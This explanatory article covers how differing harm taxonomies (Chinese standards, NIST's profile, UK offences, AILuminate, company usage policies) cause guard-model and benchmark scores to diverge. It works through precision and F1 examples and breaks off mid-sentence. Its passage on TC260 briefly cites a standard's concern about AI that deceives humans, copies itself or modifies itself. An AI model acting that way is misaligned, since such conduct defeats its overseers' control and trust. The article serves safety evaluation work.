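# How differing harm taxonomies affect AI safety classifiers and benchmarks

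## What a harm taxonomy is and how a mismatch produces errors

A harm taxonomy is a list of categories of harmful content or conduct, each with a definition, that people or software use to label text and images. Most include violence, hate speech, sexual content and self-harm. AI companies write them to decide what their models may produce, governments and standards bodies to specify which risks developers should manage, and researchers to build tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has proposed a common list, but many organisations still use their own definitions, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), which introduced a safety benchmark for Arabic.

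A taxonomy becomes a safety policy when someone adds rules for what a model may and may not produce, including any exceptions. Developers often enforce the policy with a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and may also assign a harm category. Evaluators test the guard model on a benchmark, a fixed set of labeled examples. The benchmark has its own taxonomy, which may not match the guard model's.

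*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who trains a guard model to flag every critical medical query. A healthcare startup adopts the model but wants to allow general explanations about wellness and refuse only diagnostic prescriptions. When the model flags wellness advice, it makes an error under the startup's policy, even though it is doing what it was trained to do.

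Transfer is how well a classifier or benchmark built on one taxonomy performs when the labels come from another. Poor transfer is one problem with having many taxonomies. Another is that the way a taxonomy divides up harm can hide the rare and catastrophic kinds.

### From policy text to benchmark score

Several steps lie between a written policy and a published score, and people make choices at each of them.

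The policy text usually contains more than category names. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, separates platform rules into regulated content, review context, exceptions and enforcement effects. A platform may prohibit posts that depict or mock sexual violence, allow the same material when someone shares it to condemn the violence, and age-restrict other material. A binary "safe" or "unsafe" label loses these distinctions. For example, age-restricted material does not clearly fit either label.

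The annotation guide comes next, and turns the policy into instructions for the people who label examples. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. When instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement, and the resulting inconsistent labels hindered the model's training. The team therefore held regular sessions on the cases where outside annotators and in-house auditors disagreed, and rewrote the instructions afterwards. For each category, the auditors also checked ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%. They treated their own labels as correct, so the "ground truth" in such a system is one group's reading of the guide.

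Even careful people applying the same taxonomy disagree on some labels. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under Bluesky's own taxonomy, and a third settled disputes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.813, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Among posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already acted on, the researchers judged 83.7% unsafe and the rest, about one in six, safe. Because some disagreement occurs even under a single taxonomy, it would be a mistake to attribute a low score entirely to differences between taxonomies.

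Developers then train the guard model on the labelled examples. For example, Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses the categories of its taxonomy as the classifier's classes, with guidelines that define what is allowed in each. In-house experts used this taxonomy and its guidelines to label 13,997 prompts and responses. The labelled prompts included 3,915 cases of criminal planning but only 89 of suicide and self-harm, so categories that a taxonomy lists as equals can have very different amounts of training data.

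After training, the model's parameters encode the policy. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) notes that conventional classifiers learn their decision boundary from a fixed annotation scheme, so a change of policy can require new labelled data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which documents a small guard model with Russian-language test categories, states that its taxonomy "encodes one deployment policy" and that operators with a different policy should relabel the data and retune the model.

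The last step is the score. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it did better on a set of tests someone built. Someone also chose the list of harms those tests are based on.

### The measures

Suppose a benchmark holds 100 messages, of which 20 are unsafe. A guard model flags 25 messages, and 15 of those 25 are unsafe.

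- Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model flags: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the model wrongly flags: 10/80 = 0.125.

F1 also equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flagged items and the number of unsafe items, which here is 2 × 15 / (25 + 20) = 0.67.

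Plain accuracy would be misleading. The guard model in the example is right on 85 of 100 messages, but a model that never flagged anything would be right on 80. The problem is far worse in live traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so a self-harm filter that flagged nothing would be 99.96% accurate. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common unsafe items are. If the example had 8,000 safe messages instead of 80, with the same 20 unsafe messages and the same false-positive rate of 0.125, the model would raise 1,000 false alarms alongside its 15 correct flags, and precision would fall to about 0.015.

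### The label as a rule

All of these measures need a label for each item, and the label comes from the taxonomy. One can write the label as a rule:

*An item x is unsafe under taxonomy T if, for at least one category c in T, its severity s(c, x) reaches that category's threshold t(c). Otherwise it is safe.*

The rule combines two ideas from the literature, that a single category is enough to flag content and that harm comes in degrees. Inan and colleagues take the highest of a classifier's category scores as its overall score, and Mazzoni and Failla treat a post as a violation if it breaks any applicable rule. For degrees of harm, the OpenAI taxonomy of 2022 grades sexual content from S0 to S3 and sets its threshold just above S0, which allows sex education but not erotica. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses five tiers for every category: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme.

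An item is therefore unsafe only relative to a taxonomy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) demonstrates this with 62 pairs of images and five invented policies. The share of images that count as unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which rules out, for example, a photograph of a couple embracing.

The rule can vary between taxonomies in its categories, its definition of severity within a category, and its threshold.

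A scope difference occurs when one taxonomy has a category that another lacks. If a user asks a chatbot for the full text of a new novel, the request is labelled unsafe under a taxonomy with a copyright category and safe under one without it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* has this gap between its own training and test data, because three of its test categories (extremism, copyright infringement and military conflict) have no training class. A missing category does not always change the label. An item is unsafe if it fits any one category, so a neighbouring category may still catch it. Some taxonomies provide for this. Llama Guard's "criminal planning" category, for example, covers crimes that fit nowhere else on its list.

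A boundary difference arises when two taxonomies share a category name but put different things inside it. For example, if a user hints at wanting to hurt themselves and the chatbot gives a warm, entirely supportive answer without a link to a health resource, Llama Guard's guidelines count that answer as a violation. OpenAI's 2022 definition of self-harm content covers graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for the act, so the same answer passes. A crosswalk, which is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another, would still pair the two categories. Image datasets have the same problem. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes Google's image classifier, applied its own policy to an existing dataset and found that some pictures labeled "violence" did not violate its rule on violence and gore.

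In a threshold difference, the two taxonomies cover the same content but differ in how severe it must be to count as unsafe. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark around this difference. Its strict setting counts only benign items as safe, the moderate setting also includes low-severity items, and the loose setting includes everything up to moderate severity. An insult that annotators rate as moderate severity is unsafe in the strict and moderate settings but safe in the loose one, although neither the text nor the category's definition has changed.

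A fourth difference is the choice of x, which is separate from the taxonomy. A label may describe the user's prompt or the model's response, and one can be safe when the other is unsafe. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. The reverse also happens, as when a user asks for help with a bomb and the model refuses. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of supervision systems, therefore treats harmful requests and harmful responses as separate detection tasks, even though it uses one taxonomy for both. A guard model that reads prompts will look inaccurate on a benchmark that labels responses, even if both use the same categories.

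In practice, it can be unclear whether a disagreement concerns the boundary or the threshold, because policies rarely state a severity scale. The strict policy on embraces, for example, could reflect either a broad definition of sexual content or a very low threshold for it. The distinction still matters because an operator can sometimes change a threshold with a single setting, while a new definition usually requires new labels. Inan and colleagues add that two policies could set different thresholds for what they allow even if their taxonomies aligned perfectly.

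### How a perfect classifier loses to a mediocre one

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that, of 1,000 items, 300 are unsafe under taxonomy A, 400 are unsafe under taxonomy B, and 240 are unsafe under both. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

A perfect classifier for A flags exactly the 300 items that are unsafe under A. If an evaluator scores it with B's labels, 240 of those flags are correct, so precision is 0.80. Since 400 items are unsafe under B, recall is 240 / 400, or 0.60, and F1 is 2 × 240 / (300 + 400), or 0.69. The evaluator counts 60 false alarms and 160 missed harmful items, even though the classifier made no mistakes under A.

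A mediocre classifier trained on B flags 400 items, 300 of them correctly, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. On a leaderboard that uses B's labels, it ranks above the perfect classifier for A.

| Classifier, scored with B's labels | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for A | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Mediocre for B | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
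| Perfect for A, after a perfect threshold change | 360 | 300 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The 0.69 is twice the overlap of the two sets divided by the sum of their sizes, and it contains no information about the classifier's skill. Statisticians use the same formula to measure how far two observers agree. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) calls it the proportion of positive agreement, also known as the F1 score. In the paper's hypothetical example, one obstetrician rates six of 20 fetal heart rate recordings abnormal, and another rates nine abnormal, including the same six. Positive agreement is 2 × 6 / (6 + 9) = 0.80. This figure alone doesn't show that the first obstetrician is worse at reading recordings, since the second may have a lower bar for "abnormal". Readers are more likely to draw that kind of conclusion from a benchmark score, because a benchmark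 treats one of the two observers as correct.

The formula is also symmetrical, so a perfect classifier for B, scored with A's labels, would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.80 and the same F1 of 0.69. A classifier for A can score above 0.69 on this benchmark only by labelling some items incorrectly under A.

The F1 score depends on which items the benchmark contains. Suppose that 100 of the 160 missed items belong to categories that A lacks. Without those 100 items, B's unsafe set would shrink to 300 and F1 would be 2 × 240 / (300 + 300) = 0.80, with both taxonomies unchanged. A high score across two taxonomies may therefore mean that they agree, or only that the benchmark contains few items on which they differ.

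An operator who sees the low recall might try to make the classifier more sensitive by lowering its threshold. Suppose the other 60 missed items belong to categories that both lists share but score below A's threshold, and the change catches all 60 without adding a false alarm. The classifier then flags 360 items, 300 of them correctly, and F1 rises to 2 × 300 / (360 + 400) = 0.79, the most this adjustment can achieve. The classifier still misses the 100 items in the missing categories, because changing a threshold doesn't add a category. Even if the operator could also remove the 60 false alarms, F1 would reach only 0.86.

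Actual adjustments will usually do worse, because the number an operator can turn up or down is often not a measure of severity. For guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", Ding and colleagues computed a score from the weight the model gave to each answer:

*p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))*

Here z is the model's raw score for each word. The result is the model's confidence in the label it learned. A mild insult that is easy to recognise may score higher than a serious threat in veiled language, so lowering the cut-off does not reliably add the next most severe items.

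When Inan and colleagues compared moderation tools across taxonomies, they counted an item as flagged if the tool assigned it to any of its own categories, whether or not that category matched the benchmark's. With this method, evaluators don't have to map categories subjectively, but some of the 240 shared items could be accidental agreements, where A flags a post for profanity and B flags the same post for a threat. Overlap on the safe/unsafe label is therefore an upper limit on how far two taxonomies agree about what is wrong with an item.

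### Fine labels can merge, coarse labels cannot split

Evaluators often try to repair a mismatch with a crosswalk, which maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. This works only from the finer taxonomy to the coarser one. Suppose one taxonomy has separate categories for threats, with 60 items, and weapon instructions, with 40, while another has a single violence category that covers both. Evaluators can merge the two smaller categories to get 100 violence items. But if they start with 100 items labeled only "violence", they have to reread them to find the 40 that contain weapon instructions.

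The crosswalk in *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset with its own taxonomy, contains several such cases. OpenAI's single violence category corresponds to three Aegis categories: violence, criminal planning, and guns and illegal weapons. OpenAI's "safe" corresponds to both "safe" and "needs caution". Merging works only if each fine category fits wholly inside one coarse category. Profanity does not, because the crosswalk lists it under OpenAI's sexual, hate and harassment categories and again under graphic violence, so the label alone does not determine where an item should go.

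Two lists can also divide the same subject differently. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited one dataset that sorts posts into hateful, abusive and neutral, and another that sorts them into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. A post that counts as abusive in the first dataset might fit any of the second's three categories, or none. *Shieldstral* (2026) is a guard model whose developers designed the training and test taxonomies independently. Ten of the twelve broad test categories have a loose counterpart in training, but no category at the finest level maps one-to-one. The developers chose this mismatch so that a good result could not come from memorising the training labels. That is a fair reason for some mismatch in testing, but the mismatch also makes a bad result harder to interpret.

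Basing a taxonomy on a public standard reduces mismatches but doesn't eliminate them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) derives seven categories from the twelve hazards in MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, partly to make results comparable across systems. But its category for harmful advice is broader than the AILuminate hazard it comes from, and two of the seven categories extend the standard.

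Severity labels, too, can be converted in only one direction. Ding and colleagues' five tiers can be reduced to strict, moderate or loose binary labels, but the tiers can't be recovered from binary labels. Most public moderation datasets have only category tags and binary labels, so Ding and colleagues had to have a language model score the examples from 0 to 100 before they could train a model on degrees of risk.

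*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, argues for fine-grained categories because they can be mapped onto another operator's policy and because separate scores for each subcategory show where a guard model fails. But finer categories leave fewer examples in each, which is why the distillation recipe's separate self-harm category has little training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* also treats label noise as a risk of fine division, whereas Markov and colleagues found that subcategories greatly reduced disagreement among annotators. Perhaps both are right, and the effect on label quality depends on whether the extra categories resolve hard cases or create new boundaries for annotators to disagree about.

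When the existing labels are too coarse or group harms differently from the new taxonomy, the remaining option is to relabel the items. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) did this for samples combined from nine safety datasets, because mapping the old labels directly onto a shared taxonomy introduced mismatch and noise. Three language models from different companies relabelled every item under the new taxonomy. The paper accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 items. The disputed conversations went to annotators, who were given strict definitions and worked examples.

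## What governments and standards bodies list as harmful

Anyone who relabels a dataset has to decide whose definitions to apply. Official lists are an obvious choice because regulators or large industry groups back them. But the source documents serve different purposes, and many of the entries don't describe anything a guard model could find in a chatbot's answer.

### Three kinds of list

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) shows the problem within one document. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it wrote the requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They are of three kinds:

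- Content hazards are things that a response may contain. An appendix lists 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism or discriminating by gender, and for most of them a person can read a response and decide whether the risk is present.
- Duties on providers are things that a company must do. For example, it must get consent before training on personal information, give its annotators safety training, and offer users a convenient way to keep their inputs out of the training data. Reading a response can't show whether the company did any of this.
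- Dangerous capabilities are things that a model may be able to do. One sentence asks providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Evaluators usually look for such abilities by setting the model tasks, because its everyday answers reveal little about them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label its output, and manage risks in the largest models and in "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. It has no list of forbidden output. Benchmarks made of prompts and responses mostly test for content hazards, so a developer could break a law like this even if its model passed every content test.

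A single list can also mix different kinds of risk. One of TC260's 31 risks is the use of algorithms, data or platforms for monopolistic behaviour. A company does this, and a guard model cannot detect it by reading chatbot answers. TC260 still requires the classification models that companies use for filtering to cover all 31 risks.

### China's 31 risks

The appendix divides the risks into five groups.

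| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism or damage to unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
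| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, use of someone's likeness, reputation, honor, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that doesn't help the user |

The Chinese list has no separate entry for weapons, suicide or child sexual abuse, which most Western lists treat as core categories. Broader entries can still cover such content. The list includes promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography, and four of its five groups end with a catch-all, one of which covers anything that Chinese law prohibits. But anyone mapping the list to another taxonomy has to guess where some content belongs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

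TC260 lists 31 risks, most of them in a single line with no definition. Companies must establish their own procedures for identifying each risk, so two companies can follow the same list and label the same response differently.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since replaced the 2024 document. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), draws on TC260's text and keeps the same 31 risks with only small changes of wording. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

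The standard's legal weight is less clear than that of an ordinary regulation. *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a catalogue page from a seller of standards, lists it as "recommended", and the list of risks has moved from a "normative" appendix to one "for reference". This may change little in practice, because the body of the standard still requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of all 31 risks, and the State Administration for Market Regulation presents the standard as support for the filing and registration of AI services. A company that ignored it would presumably have to satisfy officials in some other way. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely.

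The 2025 standard has no counterpart to the sentence about deception, self-replication and weapons, so a benchmark built from the current standard alone would not test for dangerous capabilities. The omission doesn't show that Chinese officials stopped caring about these risks, because TC260 covers risks of that kind in a separate AI Safety Governance Framework.

### The American profile and the British offences

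The closest American equivalent is the Generative AI Profile, or AI 600-1, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. It is a voluntary companion to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, and names twelve risks:

1. CBRN information or capabilities
2. Confabulation, meaning confident false statements
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
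5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias or homogenization
7. Human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on AI
8. Information integrity
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration

Only some of the twelve entries in NIST's profile work as labels for a response. An annotator can judge from a response whether it is hateful, but not how much electricity the data center used or whether a supplier documented its training data. The first entry covers both a content hazard, information about CBRN weapons, and a capability. This mixture suits the profile's purpose of helping organisations manage risk, but it causes problems when someone treats the profile as comparable to another list because both have twelve entries.

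NIST produced the profile under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework. Making the same change to the profile would affect at least three of its twelve risks. NIST (2025) still linked to the profile in a report that November.

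The UK built its list from existing crimes. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of "priority" illegal content, and search services have had similar duties. The priority offences include terrorism, child sexual exploitation and abuse, threats, stalking, encouraging suicide, supplying drugs and weapons, human trafficking, extreme pornography, fraud and foreign interference. Because each entry refers to an offence in a statute, the British list is better defined than the Chinese or American ones. But offences often depend on facts outside the text, such as the sender's intent, so an annotator who sees only a prompt and a response may be unable to tell whether a message is fraud.

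### AILuminate's twelve hazards

MLCommons wrote its list specifically for testing chatbots, and it shows. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* describes the first version, v0.5, a proof of concept that identified thirteen hazards and tested seven. Version 1.0 followed in December 2024, with twelve hazards and prompts for all of them. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, sort the twelve into three groups:

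- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialized advice, which covers elections, finance, health and law.

An organisation that adopts the standard can leave out any contextual hazard that doesn't matter for its product. The ten hazards that aren't contextual are meant as a minimum for all models in all regions, and Ghosh and colleagues expect some companies to be stricter.

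Each hazard has a definition of acceptable and unacceptable responses. For most of the crimes, a response may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. For child sexual exploitation, even a description of the abuse is unacceptable. Across all the hazards, annotators mark ambiguous content as benign, let models repeat common knowledge that is too general to act on, and allow a character in a story to say things that the chatbot itself may not. For example, a bank robber in a film script may urge an accomplice to go through with the heist.

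Much of what counts as harmful depends on these rules, and a dataset that borrows only the twelve category names loses them. Even careful summaries can contain errors. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons AILuminate*, a page in its guide to trust and safety, prints part of the definition of hate under "Privacy". A developer who copied the page would train a model to treat insults as privacy violations and ignore leaked bank details. The page also lists using indiscriminate weapons as unacceptable, while the original definition mentions only creating them.

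AILuminate's list of hazards has barely changed since v1.0. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported the addition of French that February, and MLCommons still describes the benchmark as covering twelve hazard categories. Its draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, uses the same twelve. The main safety test uses a single prompt and response, so it excludes bias and other hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions.

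AILuminate thus covers little besides content hazards. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons sees the benchmark mainly as a measure of how readily systems give hazardous responses to malicious or vulnerable users. A refusal to explain how to make anthrax counts as a success, whether or not the model could have given correct instructions.

### What 24 policies had in common in 2024

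*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the most detailed comparison of official and company lists. It merged eight government documents and 16 company policies into a single taxonomy. The government documents were the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, Biden's executive order in the United States, and five documents from China, including TC260's 2024 requirements. The company policies came from nine developers, and the researchers sorted those policies into 13 sets.

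The researchers read each document line by line and extracted the risks it explicitly named. They reworded overlapping descriptions to give each risk a single name, then grouped the risks into increasingly broad categories, creating a taxonomy with four levels. They did this by hand, without language models, to avoid errors from hallucination.

| Top-level group | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
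| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

The researchers produced 132 of the 314 risks, or 42%, by combining lists. For discrimination, they paired every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, caste and pregnancy, which gave 60 risks. They produced the other 72, for privacy, in the same way. These combinations may help someone write a thorough set of test prompts, but their share of the total doesn't measure how much governments and companies worry about discrimination and privacy.

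The researchers compared the governments at level 3, because the European and American documents were rarely more specific than that. They found 23 of the 45 categories in the EU documents and 23 in the Chinese ones. The study gives both 20 and 16 for the American order. Only seven of the EU categories carry mandatory requirements under the AI Act. Many of the others appear in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims.

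All three jurisdictions shared ten categories, although the text puts the number at seven:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- unauthorized privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
- discriminatory activities
- other unlawful or criminal activities

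Most of the listed harms concern how organisations use AI. The lists omit weapons and child sexual abuse, the usual examples of harms that everyone agrees on. Presumably governments had little reason to repeat in an AI law what their criminal law already covered, so the omission is weak evidence of what they tolerate.

Some categories appeared in only one jurisdiction. Only the Chinese documents named disruption of social order or damage to "dignity, honor and reputation". Only the EU documents addressed the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. Only the American order named harm to workers, such as undue surveillance and worse job quality. No company policy mentioned harm to workers either.

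The company policies overlapped on a different set of harms. All 13 sets covered harassment, criminal activity and two privacy categories, and all except Baidu's user agreement covered child sexual abuse content.

The study excluded responsible scaling policies, in which developers say how they will track abilities such as help with biological weapons, because the researchers wanted legal prohibitions that they could compare with government rules. The taxonomy therefore should not be used to judge how much attention companies pay to dangerous capabilities. A longer list is also not always better. For example, the study describes some of the risks that Chinese regulators push companies to avoid, such as "damaging state interests", as amounting to censorship.

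The comparison is also a snapshot of mid-2024, and its sources have changed since:

- The United States revoked the executive order, the study's only American government document. The finding about what three jurisdictions share therefore no longer describes American policy, and none of the other 23 documents names harm to workers.
- The 2025 national standard took over from TC260's requirements, though with the same 31 risks.
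- The AI Act had not yet entered into force when the study appeared. It did so in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages.
- OpenAI had already replaced its 2023 usage policy, which the researchers included alongside the 2024 version to show how the wording changed.

The AIR-Bench benchmark uses a taxonomy with categories from 24 documents, including some that no longer apply. Of the 24, the GDPR and China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services remain in force.

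### Three items under four lists

Counting categories doesn't show how the lists treat a particular piece of content. Three examples give a better idea.

| Item | Chinese standard | AILuminate | NIST profile | UK priority offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay urging a ruling party to give up power | Possibly subversion, or harm to national image or stability | No category | No category | No category |
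| Damaging false claim about a living person | Reputation or honor | Defamation, if verifiably false | No separate category | Not a priority offence |
| Sexual drawing of an invented child | Obscenity or pornography | Text only, and unclear for fiction | Synthetic child abuse material, but no rule for drawings | Illegal if it meets the test for prohibited images |

Taxonomies differ on criticism of a state or its leaders mainly in whether they cover it. AILuminate has no category for it, and its definition of hate explicitly permits responses that demean people for their profession or political affiliation. A crude insult about a president's record in office would be allowed.

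The Chinese standard doesn't define how harsh a criticism must be before it harms the national image, so the label depends on where a company draws the line. The State Administration for Market Regulation also has companies test their models on questions that the models should answer, including some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A guard model that flagged every mention of these subjects would fail that test, so a Chinese provider needs one that can tell an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one. Training on AILuminate's hazards would not teach a guard model this distinction.

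The lists include defamation but don't share a definition of it. Ghosh and colleagues count a claim as defamation only if it is verifiably false, likely to injure someone's reputation, and about a living person, so a true report of a politician's fraud conviction is acceptable. The Chinese standard lists defamation of reputation and defamation of honor as separate risks but defines neither, so readers can't tell from the list alone whether truth is a defence.

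AILuminate's definition of defamation also has a small gap. It expressly permits damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years and forbids them about the living, but neither rule covers someone who died ten years ago. This will rarely matter for a benchmark, though it shows that even one of the more careful definitions leaves cases for annotators to settle. In NIST's profile, a false accusation would come under confabulation if the model got it wrong, or information integrity if someone spread it deliberately. In Britain, defamation is a matter for civil courts, so it does not appear on a list of crimes.

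Sexual images of fictional minors are even harder to classify. AILuminate forbids responses that describe the sexual abuse of "people under the age of 18" and does not mention fictional characters. It makes an allowance for stories, but its example is about a character encouraging a crime, so it is unclear whether the allowance covers these images. An annotator could instead flag the response as pornography under the sexual content hazard. But that hazard is contextual, so a company that runs an adult fiction service may have turned it off. The label then depends only on whether a fictional child counts as a person.

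The Chinese standard lists the promotion of obscenity and pornography, whatever the age of the people depicted, so a classifier for that category could flag the drawing correctly without being able to tell it from a drawing of adults. The UK list is the most explicit of the four. Its priority offences include possession of a prohibited image of a child, which covers non-photographic images such as drawings and cartoons if they meet the offence's tests for pornographic and grossly offensive content. Indecent photographs of children fall under separate offences.

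### Is there a common core?

There is a good case that the lists agree on the most important harms. MLCommons wanted a minimum list that would apply across regions, and the volunteers who wrote it came from companies, universities and civil society. Nearly every company policy in the 2024 study named child sexual abuse content. AILuminate and NIST's profile both name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and TC260's 2024 requirements mentioned biological and chemical ones. The 2024 study also found that governments agreed on details within some shared categories. On automated decisions, for example, the EU, the US and China all mentioned algorithmic bias, a lack of human oversight and possible errors.

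Differences in wording hardly matter for extreme content. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are well above any plausible threshold for harm, so an annotator would probably mark them unsafe under every list here that can be used to label responses, even where they fall under a catch-all category. A guard model trained on one list should therefore do reasonably well on another list's worst cases, if its training data included enough of them.

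Most moderation decisions are less extreme, and in these cases a shared category name can be misleading. Advice on medicine, law and finance is one of the ten categories that all three jurisdictions shared in 2024, but the researchers had to group rather different rules to create it. OpenAI prohibited tailored advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of a profession.

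AILuminate and the Chinese standard also differ on medical advice. Suppose a chatbot in a medical information service recommends a useless treatment and adds that the user should consult a doctor. The answer is acceptable under AILuminate, because annotators check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. Under the Chinese standard, it is a risk if it grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. Correct advice without a disclaimer is unacceptable under AILuminate but is not a risk under the Chinese standard.

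Standards also differ on discrimination. A response that demeans nurses for being nurses is acceptable under AILuminate's hate definition, which excludes profession, but the Chinese standard lists occupation-based discrimination as a risk. Company policies differ too. The 2024 study's category for celebrating suffering combines Cohere's rule against belittling victims, Mistral's rule against denying events such as the Holocaust, and rules at DeepSeek and Baidu against whitewashing wars of aggression. Every company covered harassment, but no company's policy named more than six of the 11 specific forms the researchers found, which include threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

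The case for a common core is therefore strongest for a few severe harms and weak for whole categories. Differences between national standards also remain when a benchmark is translated. Ghosh and colleagues report that the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore-based nonprofit that helped develop AILuminate, is leading work on a Chinese-language version. MLCommons applies the same safety policies in every language, so that version will test the same twelve hazards. A model could do well on it and still not meet the standard that applies in China.

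## What company policies forbid and what open guard models detect

AI companies also write their own lists, for two purposes. A usage policy sets terms that customers accept, and customers who break them can lose access. A guard model's category list defines which texts the model is trained to classify as unsafe. Some companies publish both, and the two often don't match.

### What users agree to

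OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. They forbid customers to harass or defame people, promote suicide or eating disorders, develop weapons, break into computer systems or run political campaigns, among other things. Some of the bans have little to do with harmful text, such as those on using the service for real-money gambling or academic cheating, or training a rival model on its output. The latest revision clarified the rule on training and the protections for children and teenagers, and set out when national security and police work needs OpenAI's approval.

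Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much longer, with fifteen headings that apply to every user. The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' change-tracking page, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy bans sexually explicit content outright, while OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content involving consenting adults. It lists eight kinds of computer intrusion but exempts security work that the system's owner has authorised. It also bans sustained, needless cruelty towards Anthropic's own models. If a business uses the model to give medical, legal or financial advice, a qualified person must review the advice first, and the recipient must know that AI was involved.

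Google's one-page *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (17 December 2024) has four groups of prohibitions, covering security, deception, illegal or dangerous activities, and sexual, violent or hateful content. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite simplified the language without adding rules or changing enforcement. The policy doesn't name weapons, so a request for help with a biological weapon would have to fall under its rules on illegal substances or violence. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

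Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, has published at least three sets of rules:

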